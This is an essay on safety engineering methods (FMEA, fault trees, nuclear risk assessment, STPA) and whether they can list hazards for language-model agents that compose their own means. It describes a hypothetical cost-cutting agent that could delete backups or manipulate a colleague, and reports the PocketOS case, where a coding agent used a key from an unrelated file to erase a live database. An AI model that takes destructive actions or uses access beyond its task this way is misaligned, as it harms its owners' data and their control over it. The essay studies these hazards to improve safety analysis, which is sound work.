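# Can hazards be listed in advance when a system chooses its own means?

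## What does it mean to list hazards in advance, and what are open-ended means?

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, people list what could go wrong with a system before it goes into use, then deal with each hazard. An older approach waits for an accident and then changes the design to keep it from happening again. Makers of aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices all use hazard analysis.

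Contractors who follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, write hazards down in a hazard tracking system. According to AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, the system records each hazard, the mishap it could lead to, estimates of the risk, the countermeasures considered and chosen, proof that the risk fell, and a formal acceptance of any remaining risk. SEBoK's *System Safety* describes the aim as reducing or eliminating the identified hazards, so none of these steps apply to a hazard that nobody identified.

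### Losses, hazards and failure modes

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one of the newer methods of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count deaths, injuries, failed missions, leaks of sensitive information and loss of customer satisfaction as losses. They identify losses by asking who has a stake in the system and what those people value, then defining a loss for each value. People therefore choose the losses rather than discovering them by inspecting the machine.

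*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary to analyse a coding agent working inside an AI company. One of the six losses it lists is that humans lose control over the company's infrastructure or code.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. In Leveson and Thomas's example, people die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, a town is nearby, and the wind blows towards it. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the town, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because a hazard is a state to be prevented and aircraft are built to fly. Brake failure is also excluded because it is a possible cause of a hazard.

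Other engineers use "hazard" more loosely. MIL-STD-882E, quoted in SEBoK, defines it as any real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, which includes a worn brake pad.

A failure mode is a way a component can stop doing what it was designed to do, such as a battery no longer holding its charge or a valve sticking open. Failure modes cause many hazards, but hazards can also arise when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

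Enumerative hazard analysis means trying to make a system safe by listing in advance what can go wrong and dealing with each item. Examples include fault trees, which work back from one unwanted event to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a system component by component. It is less obvious whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's manual, is also enumerative.

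### A machine whose actions its designers fixed

An infusion pump pushes drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, a 2014 guidance document for pump makers from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, contains an unusually concrete hazard list. The list starts with four hazards of the whole system: an error in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or an electric shock. Eight tables then give more specific problems and their possible causes, grouped by where the problem starts, such as the electrics, the software or the user.

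The entries are down to earth. A drug may flow uncontrolled because a valve has broken, because the line has a leak, or because somebody placed the pump much higher than the patient, so that gravity takes over. Mobile phones may interfere with the electronics. A user may strike a key twice, or muffle the loudspeaker that sounds the alarm. Children, pets and vermin may damage the parts. (Some entries in the tables' hazard column, such as battery failure, would count for Leveson and Thomas as causes of hazards.)

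The FDA recommends that manufacturers support a hazard list in two ways. First, they should show that every hazardous situation they have identified has at least one control, and that they have tested the controls in the finished design. Anyone can check this by going down the list. Second, they should argue separately that the hazard analysis is complete, meaning that the list omits nothing important. Going down the list can't establish this, so the argument has to draw on how the analysts worked, records of past accidents, and knowledge of what the machine can do. The FDA offers its own tables only as examples and expects each manufacturer to look for more hazards.

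Knowing what a pump can do helps people list many of its hazards in advance. It can run its motor at some rate, give an extra dose on request, stop, sound an alarm and, in some models, exchange data with a network. Its surroundings can still cause unexpected problems, as the vermin show, but the pump will not respond to a blocked line by ordering a different drug from the pharmacy. Researchers at the FDA started a project on a "generic" infusion pump, which, according to a project page at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies hazards, causes and control measures common to all types of medical infusion pump, whatever their hardware or features. Such a shared list is possible because all these pumps reach the same goal in much the same way.

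Listing every hazard in advance is not easy, even for conventional machines. Leveson and Thomas think software has made it much harder to anticipate everything a system may do before people start to use it.

### Goal and means

A system's goal is the result that somebody wants from it, and its means are what it does to produce that result. The designers of an infusion pump choose both the goal, which is to give the patient a certain dose per hour, and the means, which is a motor that squeezes a tube to deliver it.

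With other systems, people supply the goal and leave the means partly open. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) call this underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, follow the links, read the papers and write up the notes. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given the subject, so its user no longer specifies which papers matter. Chan and colleagues leave consciousness out of their account of agency and list four characteristics that increase it: underspecification, acting on the world without a human in between, pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long period.

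Working without supervision is different from choosing one's own means. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no human operator. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but say they lack agency, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

A system can also behave surprisingly without having open-ended means. Chan and colleagues argue that a more agentic system searches a larger space of solutions and may find ones that no human would have found. They cite AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a baffling 37th move. But a Go board has 361 points, and AlphaGo could do little except put a stone on one of them. Its designers could have listed every move available to it on that turn, even though they could not have predicted the one it chose. AlphaGo, a thermostat and a chess engine are all algorithmic tools, meaning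 programs that act only through a fixed set of outputs chosen by their designers.

People can overlook a means even when the set of means is fixed. In another case from Leveson and Thomas, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had written the software to substitute a better-placed missile if the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from elsewhere on the aircraft. The goal was to fire at the target, and the choice of missile was a means that the software could change. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution rule, but it was part of the design, and a thorough enough reader would have found it.

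A language-model agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. These tools are general-purpose. A command line, which runs typed instructions on a computer, can be used to copy a file, erase a disk or install a new program. With email, the agent can ask anybody for anything. The model also has general knowledge from its training, such as the fact that companies keep backups or that suppliers have support desks. An agent can combine its tools and knowledge into a way of reaching its goal that appears nowhere in its design documents. Open-ended means are ways of reaching a goal that cannot be listed beforehand, because the system can compose new ones in this way.

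The agent's outputs also form a fixed set, because a keyboard has a finite number of keys. But this is little help to an analyst, who needs to know what a sequence of commands and messages will do to the company's data.

### An agent told to cut the cloud bill

Suppose a company runs its software on rented cloud computers and pays a monthly bill for them. A manager tells an office agent to cut the bill. The agent has a command line, a browser and an email account. The loss the company most wants to avoid is the permanent destruction of customer data.

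Developers already build agents for tasks of this kind, usually with fewer tools. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes one that starts when a user asks it to reduce costs or monitoring software raises a cost alert. It examines stored traces (records of how requests travelled through the company's software), weighs the savings against the information that would be lost, and prunes the traces with a purpose-built tool. In tests, the agent solved 22 of 30 scenarios. In most of its failures, it called the wrong tool, or called only one when the job needed two. An analyst could have listed such errors before the first test because the agent had so few tools to confuse.

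The office agent has many more ways to save money. A designer might not think to list the following three.

The agent could delete the backups, which cost money every month and normally go unopened. From the command line, it finds the largest stores of data, sees that nobody has used them for a year, and removes them. This lowers the bill and leaves the live customer records untouched, but those records now exist in a single copy. That is a hazard because one failed disk or one mistyped command would destroy them for good.

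The agent could ask the supplier to close an account. The company may have several, one of them apparently idle. The agent fills in a form in the browser or writes to the support desk, and the supplier deletes the account, perhaps after a grace period. Any customer data in the account will survive only if someone at the company notices in time.

The agent could also persuade a colleague to move data elsewhere. It emails someone in the sales department, explains that storage is expensive, and asks whether the old customer files could go on an office laptop instead. The colleague, who is allowed to move the files, does so and deletes the originals. If the laptop is then stolen, the data are lost, even though the agent never sent a command to a storage system.

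Each of these three routes lowers the bill, and none requires a component to fail. Individually, the agent's actions are routine office work, such as looking through files, filling in a form or writing to a colleague. Once somebody has named these routes, designers can add them to the hazard list and guard against them, but they can't list routes that nobody has thought of.

Something close to the first route happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete data stored at the cloud provider, Railway.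 In nine seconds, this erased the live database and its backups. Railway later restored the data, but by Crane's account customers had lost reservations and new signups in the meantime. An analyst might well have listed "the agent deletes the live database" beforehand, but it would have been harder to foresee that an agent working in a test environment would do so with a key from an unrelated file, to fix a login problem.

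Failures like the PocketOS case have happened elsewhere. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of operational failures of coding agents, found data loss in 31.1% of the failures it covered. The sample contains only failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail. In one case, an agent ran up $2,400 in charges over six months by setting up an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data. This is roughly the opposite of what the manager in the cloud-bill example wants.

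### The break question

The break question is whether language-model agents differ in kind from earlier algorithmic systems or only in degree. One suggestion is that the answer matters for safety practice, since engineers who cannot list a system's means in advance may need another way to make it safe. The question can also sound like one about minds, such as whether an agent understands what it does or has intentions of its own.

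## How do fault trees and FMEA build their lists?

FMEA and fault trees are two of the most widely used safety methods. In FMEA, analysts start with a system's parts and work forwards to the harm they could cause, while in a fault tree they start with a harm and work backwards to its causes. Analysts need a description of the system before they can begin either one.

### From parts to harm: FMEA

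The US military wrote down a procedure for FMEA in 1949. NASA's contractors used versions of it in the Apollo programme, Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and software firms now use it.

An FMEA team first lists the components and states what each one is for. For each component, the team then looks for failure modes, which are ways it could fail to do its job. Five prompts are common: the component may do nothing, do too much, do too little, work only some of the time, or do something nobody intended. For example, a backup program that copies a company's customer database to separate storage every night may not run at all. It may copy so much that it fills the disk, copy only some of the records, or run on some nights and not others. It may also overwrite the last good copy with an empty file.

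Next, the team traces the effects of each failure mode upwards through the system. In an aircraft's brakes, for instance, a worn seal may let fluid leak from one channel into another. The pressure in the main brake hose drops, the left wheel doesn't brake, and the aircraft drifts sideways on the runway. The team also records what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice it.

Finally, the team gives each failure mode three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice in time, so a high rating is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

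risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Here is a row for a backup job that fails silently, with made-up ratings.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Nightly backup job |
| Function | Keep a recent copy of the customer database that staff can restore |
| Failure mode | The job copies nothing but reports success |
| Cause | The password for the backup storage has expired, and the program ignores the error |
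| Effect | No recent copy exists, so a failure of the primary storage would destroy customer data |
| Present means of detection | Staff read a nightly status message, which reports success |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 |

The status message is no use because it comes from the program that has failed. If staff test the backup once a month by restoring the database from it, they will find the problem within weeks. The detection rating might then fall to 3 and the risk priority number to 108.

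Many teams used to multiply the three ratings in each row and act on every row that scored above a threshold, such as 100. This works badly because the ratings are ranks. An occurrence rating of 4 doesn't mean a failure happens twice as often as one rated 2, so the product of the three ratings has no clear meaning. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and fairly easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, while a frequent nuisance scores 4 × 6 × 5 = 120. With a threshold of 100, the team would fix the nuisance first and might never get to the failure that could kill someone.

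In 2019, AIAG and VDA, the American and German car industry associations, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. This improves the order in which they deal with the rows but doesn't help them find missing rows.

Before they start, teams also agree on ground rules. They typically assume that only one failure is present at a time and that each component receives correct inputs, including commands from software. Under the first rule, the silent backup failure harms nobody, because the primary storage still works. The team can note the danger in the effects column, as above, but they can't use FMEA to calculate how likely the two failures are to coincide. The second rule excludes cases where working equipment carries out a harmful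 command, which is a serious gap if an agent issues the commands.

### From harm to causes: fault trees

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962, while working for the US Air Force on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst picks one unwanted event, called the top event, and works out what could directly cause it. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at "basic events" that need no further explanation, usually because data exist on how often they happen.

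Gates join the events together. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. One above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. If events A and B are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't make the other any more or less likely, the probabilities are:

- AND: P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The last term in the OR formula avoids double-counting the cases where both events happen. It is tiny when the probabilities are small, so analysts often leave it out and add the two probabilities.

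Suppose the top event is that a company permanently loses its customer data. The company keeps the data on primary storage and has one backup. It can lose the data if the primary storage fails while the backup is unusable, or if somebody deletes both copies by mistake.

```
Permanent loss of customer data: about 0.0015 a year
  OR
  ├─ Both copies fail: 0.001 a year
  │    AND
  │    ├─ Primary storage fails: 0.02 a year
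  │    └─ Backup is unusable at that moment: 0.05
  └─ Someone deletes both copies by mistake: 0.0005 a year
```

The primary storage has a 0.02 probability of failing in a given year, or once in 50 years on average. The backup has a 0.05 probability of being unusable when the company needs it. Multiplying these gives a 0.001 probability that both fail, and mistaken deletion adds 0.0005. The total is about 0.0015 a year, or one loss in roughly 670 years.

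The 0.05 could come from the silent failure in the FMEA row. Suppose the backup job breaks silently about once in ten years, and staff test a restore once a year. A broken job then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the backup is unusable about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%.

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

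1. The primary storage fails and the backup is unusable.
2. Someone deletes both copies by mistake.

Analysts look first for minimal cut sets with only one event, because that event alone is enough to cause the failure. Mistaken deletion is one of these, and it accounts for a third of the risk here. Monthly backup tests would cut the risk from the first route from 0.001 to less than 0.0001 a year, but the total would still be almost 0.0006, nearly all of it from mistaken deletion. The company would then do better to stop any one person from deleting both copies.

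Real trees can have thousands of basic events, and analysts use software to find the minimal cut sets.

### What the 0.0015 depends on

The analyst needs a full list of the parts. If an engineer copied the database to a test server and told nobody, that server appears in neither the FMEA nor the fault tree.

The analyst also needs to know what each part is supposed to do, because a failure mode is a way the part can fail to do it. Storage that erases a file on command has worked as intended, so an FMEA of the storage hardware would have no row for mistaken deletion. An FMEA of the rental cars' anti-theft devices might likewise have had no row for the ferry. A fault tree can include mistaken deletion, as this one does, but only if somebody thinks of it.

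Failure rates must also stay roughly stable. The figure of 0.02 would normally come from records of similar equipment, and it becomes unreliable if the equipment ages or the company starts to use it differently. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers this problem for nuclear plants. (PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, uses fault trees and related methods to estimate how likely accidents are.) The simplest models assume that components fail at a constant rate. The events that matter most are rare, so there is little data for estimating their rates, and analyses typically leave out the effects of ageing.

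Multiplying 0.02 by 0.05 also assumes that the two failures are independent. They may not be if both copies are in the same building or the same cloud account. Suppose that in one case out of ten, whatever destroys the primary storage destroys the backup too. The probability of losing both copies becomes 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.0029 a year, almost three times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They can include it in the tree only if they suspect the connection and estimate its probability.

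Even if all these assumptions hold, the lists are complete only relative to the description of the system. Given the tree above, a computer can find every minimal cut set and prove that it has missed none. But suppose that both copies are in one cloud account, the company's payment card expires, and the supplier eventually deletes the account. If the analyst didn't think of this, the computer will still find two minimal cut sets and a total of 0.0015. If such a deletion happens once in 500 years, the true total is about 0.0035, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error. (An agent told to save money might close the account deliberately.) An FMEA has the same limit, since checking every row can't show that the list of components is right.

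### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have argued about this limit for half a century. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began studying how likely serious reactor accidents were. Some of its staff were nervous. The American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one official, Stephen Hanauer, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

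Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. His team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. The team used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. They put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

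In the study's executive summary, the team wrote that they had "no way of proving" that they had considered every accident sequence that mattered, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk significantly. They could draw on over 20 years of earlier analysis. They also knew that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and they knew which physical processes could melt it.

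The argument from physics is good but limited. Whatever starts an accident, the fuel has to overheat, so analysts can organise their search around the ways cooling can fall short. The data-loss tree is similar, because the company loses its data only when every copy is gone. But analysts can't work out from these conditions alone how many different events lead to them, or how likely those events are.

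In 1977, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They judged fault trees and event trees sound and recommended that the NRC use them more. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that it was less precise than the study implied. Rasmussen's team had given an uncertainty of a factor of five, which the reviewers thought was too small.

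Some of their sharpest criticism was about how Rasmussen's team handled common-cause failures. The team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods are independent, all three fail once in a trillion times. If instead all of them fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the figure is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

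They preferred an estimate from operating records. In 659 reactor-years, there had been one known case of a shutdown system that would not have worked, and staff found it during a test. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average. By the same reasoning as for the untested backup, this gives a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system fails when needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

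The group also concluded that a mathematically complete set of fault trees and event trees was "conceptually impossible". It asked instead whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to risk. The reviewers called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. By that standard, the analyst of the data-loss tree can miss any number of routes if together they add less than 0.0015 a year. This test is more sensible than requiring a complete list, but to apply it analysts need some idea of how likely the unlisted routes are.

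For reactors, the reviewers looked to experience. In the three years since the study came out, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early warnings might have begun to appear if the study had missed a major kind of accident. The reviewers knew of none, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some concluded that missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that a core melt was much less likely than the operating record alone could show.

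The power industry took a more favourable view of the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis group's findings with those of EPRI, the industry's research institute, argued that the study's numbers were most likely quite pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979, the NRC responded to the review with a policy statement withdrawing any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which contained the reassurance about completeness (NRC, 1979). Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a stuck valve, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had listed small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, but Lewis and colleagues had complained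 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. Listing the right kind of accident was therefore not enough to prevent it.

A reactor can also differ from the one the analysts described. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shut-off that, by the team's calculation, made one type of core melt ten times less likely. Many of the other reactors did not have this shut-off in 1975.

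Nuclear engineers use the term completeness uncertainty for uncertainty about risks that an analysis leaves out. Drouin and colleagues divide it into known and unknown gaps. Known gaps are risks that analysts chose to leave out, perhaps because they had no accepted method, as with the effects of how a plant's owners organise its work, or too little time or money, as with fires that an earthquake starts. A plant's owner can extend the analysis to cover such a risk, or use a bounding analysis to show that even the worst outcome experts find credible would barely change the total risk. For example, the company with the data-loss tree might not have studied fires. It can safely leave them out if even a pessimistic estimate has a fire destroying both copies only once in 100,000 years.

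NRC staff check this reasoning when a plant's owner uses a risk assessment to support a request, such as a licence change. If the analysis omits something relevant without adequate justification, they can reject the request as a risk-informed application. They also demand more evidence when the estimated risk is close to the limit.

None of this works for a risk nobody has thought of, because bounding a risk requires knowing what it is. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins, which make equipment stronger than the analysis requires. Their guidance also includes monitoring plants in operation and correcting problems as they appear. It revises the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) and was still the latest version on the NRC's website in August 2026.

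## Does STPA escape the need for a list?

Engineers designed FMEA and fault trees for machines whose accidents usually began with a broken part. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers in systems whose parts all work. An STPA analyst doesn't need a list of failures but still has to list controllers, commands, contexts and causes.

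### Accidents in which nothing broke

In 1999, as the Mars Polar Lander descended on its engines, sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut the engines off at once. The legs normally also produced false signals when they unfolded in the air, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software registered a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The sensors had worked and the software had met its requirements.

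*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a similar accident at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. In 2014, operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone thought the liquid could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid and the pellets reacted and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. Every safety device had worked as designed until then, and the closed outlet would have counted as a success in an FMEA of the protection system.

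Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the habit of studying parts separately and then combining the results. This works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. These assumptions were roughly true of older electromechanical machines, but software connects parts in many more ways.

Software doesn't wear out. When it contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, and the requirements were wrong. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that it makes little sense to assign a probability to a flawed requirement, as a fault-tree analyst would to a valve sticking. The requirement is either flawed or it isn't, and engineers who know about the flaw can fix it.

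Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers state constraints on the system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in the reactor. Accidents happen when the system's controls fail to enforce a constraint. The cause may be a component failure, such as a broken valve, but it may also be a missing sensor or a manager who never ordered new tests of the catalyst.

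STPA is the method for applying this model before an accident. According to Leveson, engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has published an assessment of it, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024).

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas explain the method with the wheel brakes of an aircraft.

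The analyst first chooses the losses and works out which hazards lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise listing about seven to ten hazards, because it is easier to see what is missing from a short list. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. "The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" becomes "the aircraft must keep a safe distance from other objects on the ground".

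In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. A controller is a person or program that gives commands, which Leveson and Thomas call control actions. In the example, the flight crew command an automatic brake controller, which commands the hydraulic brakes. Feedback, such as the speed of the wheels, travels the other way. Each controller has a process model, its working picture of the thing it controls. The Mars Polar Lander's process model was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened.

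In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands whose presence, absence, timing or duration leads to a hazard in some context. The analyst checks each command four times, once for each of these factors.

| Type | Example for the automatic brake controller |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It does not brake after landing, although the crew have armed it |
| Provided | It brakes during a normal take-off |
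| Wrong time or order | It brakes too late after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Every entry needs a context. The crew want to brake after landing, but braking during take-off could be disastrous. If a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design.

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe command might not take effect. For instance, the brake controller may not brake after landing because its process model still shows the aircraft in the air. This could happen if the wheels slide on a wet runway and don't spin fast enough to signal a touchdown, if a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, or if a sensor fails. Leveson and Thomas end their list of such reasons with "Etc."

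### Complete relative to what?

Leveson and Thomas write that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". If a command helps cause a hazard, the controller either didn't give it or did. If it did, the problem was giving it at all, when it started, or how long it lasted. (Braking too hard or in the wrong direction belongs to the "provided" type.) But analysts added commands that last too long only in 2011, after a more systematic procedure turned up cases they had missed.

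This proof covers only the table's headings, not the entries under them. An analyst who knows that a command can come too late doesn't yet know which commands exist or in which contexts lateness matters.

Thomas's 2012 report partly fills in the entries. He writes an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is whether it gives or withholds the command CA, and C is the context. He then breaks the context into variables with a few possible values each.

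His example is a controller for train doors, with three hazards: the doors close on somebody, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or passengers can't get out in an emergency. The analyst can identify the relevant variables from these hazards. A computer combines their values, and engineers judge each combination. The results for the command "open the doors" are as follows.

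| Train | Emergency? | Position | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | Only if somebody is caught in the doorway |

Timing needs a separate check, since opening the doors too late in an emergency is also hazardous. If a context has "yes" in both of the last two columns, no rule for the controller is safe, and a computer can flag the conflict. Thomas assumes that passengers can escape a fire on a moving train by going into the next carriage. If they couldn't, the fire would be such a conflict, and the engineers would have to change the train.

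Thomas points out that the computer's list contains every hazardous combination along with many harmless ones, so the engineers' job is "essentially a trimming exercise" in which they only cross out entries. This is a stronger guarantee than an FMEA team can offer, but the list is complete only relative to five inputs: the hazards, the controllers, their commands, the variables and the variables' values. If nobody had listed the third hazard, "emergency" would drop out of the table, and the engineers would mark opening the doors away from a platform as hazardous in every case. The doors would then stay shut if the train caught fire and stopped in a tunnel. The computer would have made no mistake, just as it makes none when it finds every minimal cut set of a fault tree that is missing a branch.

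The tables also grow quickly. Four variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. The door controller can give or withhold each of four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so there are 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations. Ten such variables would give 8,192. *FSTPA-I* (2013), a paper on formalising part of the method, criticised STPA for requiring engineers to check every possible command in every possible context by hand. Thomas's software reduces that work, but somebody must first supply the five inputs.

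For the fourth step, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a similar structure. He sorts the scenarios behind an unsafe command into four classes:

1. The controller receives correct information and gives the command anyway.
2. The controller receives inadequate information.
3. The controller doesn't give the command, but the process receives it from somewhere else.
4. The process doesn't receive the command but behaves as if it had.

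Thomas thinks that this structure could allow mathematical proofs that the scenarios cover every case. He also reports that in eight years of trials, on projects from satellites to software at Google, it has always turned up scenarios that people had overlooked. This record is a good reason to use the new structure, but it also suggests that earlier STPA analyses had gaps, even though the analysts already had the four types of unsafe control action. With the classes, the analyst knows only where to look and still has to ask why a controller would give the command. Thomas warns that the answer may have to come from experts on the particular system.

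### The agent that cuts the cloud bill

Consider again the office agent that has to lower its company's cloud bill, using a command line, a browser and an email account.

The loss is the permanent destruction of customer data. The analyst can start with one hazard, which is that the data exist in fewer than two independent copies. The constraint is that two independent copies must exist at all times. The three routes named earlier (deleting the backups, having the supplier close an account, and persuading a colleague to move files to a laptop) all lead to this hazard, so the analyst has covered them without thinking of any of them.

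The control structure is harder to draw. The manager gives the agent its task and can stop it. The agent sends commands to the cloud storage and requests to the supplier, and gets back command output, bills and replies. The colleague is difficult to place because Leveson and Thomas distinguish control, which involves authority, from influence, and the agent has no authority over the colleague. The analyst would therefore draw the colleague as another controller, who can move and delete files and who receives information from the agent by email. The analyst would do the same for everyone else who can affect the data and whom the agent can reach.

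The diagram can omit arrows as well as people. At PocketOS, a coding agent erased the live database. An analyst working from the agent's assigned task would have drawn an arrow from the agent to the test environment but none to the database. The agent gained access to the database when it found a digital key in an unrelated file.

In the third step, the analyst takes the control action "run a command" and goes through the four types.

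| Type | Example for the agent's "run a command" |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It pauses the nightly backup and does not run the command to restart it |
| Provided | It runs a command that would leave fewer than two copies of the customer data |
| Wrong time or order | It deletes the old storage before it has checked the new copy |
| Wrong duration | It stops a copying job before the job has reached the last record |

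The second entry covers any destructive command, however unusual, but it only repeats the hazard. Leveson and Thomas treat such an entry as a mistake. Their example, "provides Brake command resulting in a collision", gives the result but not the context, so engineers can hardly derive a requirement from it. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to label a control action simply "Commands" when they know the type of command, but "run a command" is an accurate label for an agent with a command line.

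The door controller has four commands, and a few variables are enough to decide whether each is safe. The agent's single entry covers an unlimited number of commands, so the context has to include everything that separates a harmless command from a destructive one, including the text of the command, the contents of the files it touches, the other copies that exist, and what any script it starts will do. The analyst can still derive one variable from the hazard, the number of copies left, but needs the rest of the context to work out how a given command would change that number.

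The analyst could instead split the entry into narrower ones, such as "delete a storage volume" (a section of cloud storage that works like a disk). Thomas's procedure then works well. Deleting a volume is hazardous if it holds customer data and fewer than two checked copies exist elsewhere, so a programmer can build in a requirement that the deletion tool refuse under those conditions. But the agent can also destroy data by shortening the time the company keeps backups so that they expire overnight, by overwriting files, or by running a clean-up script that a former employee left behind. Each of these needs its own entry, and the analyst cannot know when the list is complete.

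The loss scenarios have the same problem. Suppose the agent deletes a volume that holds one of the last two copies. Thomas's four classes are easy to fill with an example each:

1. The agent has read that the volume is a backup and deletes it anyway, because its instructions mention only cost.
2. The volume's label is "old-test", and nothing the agent has seen links it to customers.
3. The agent never sends the command, but another program with the same login does.
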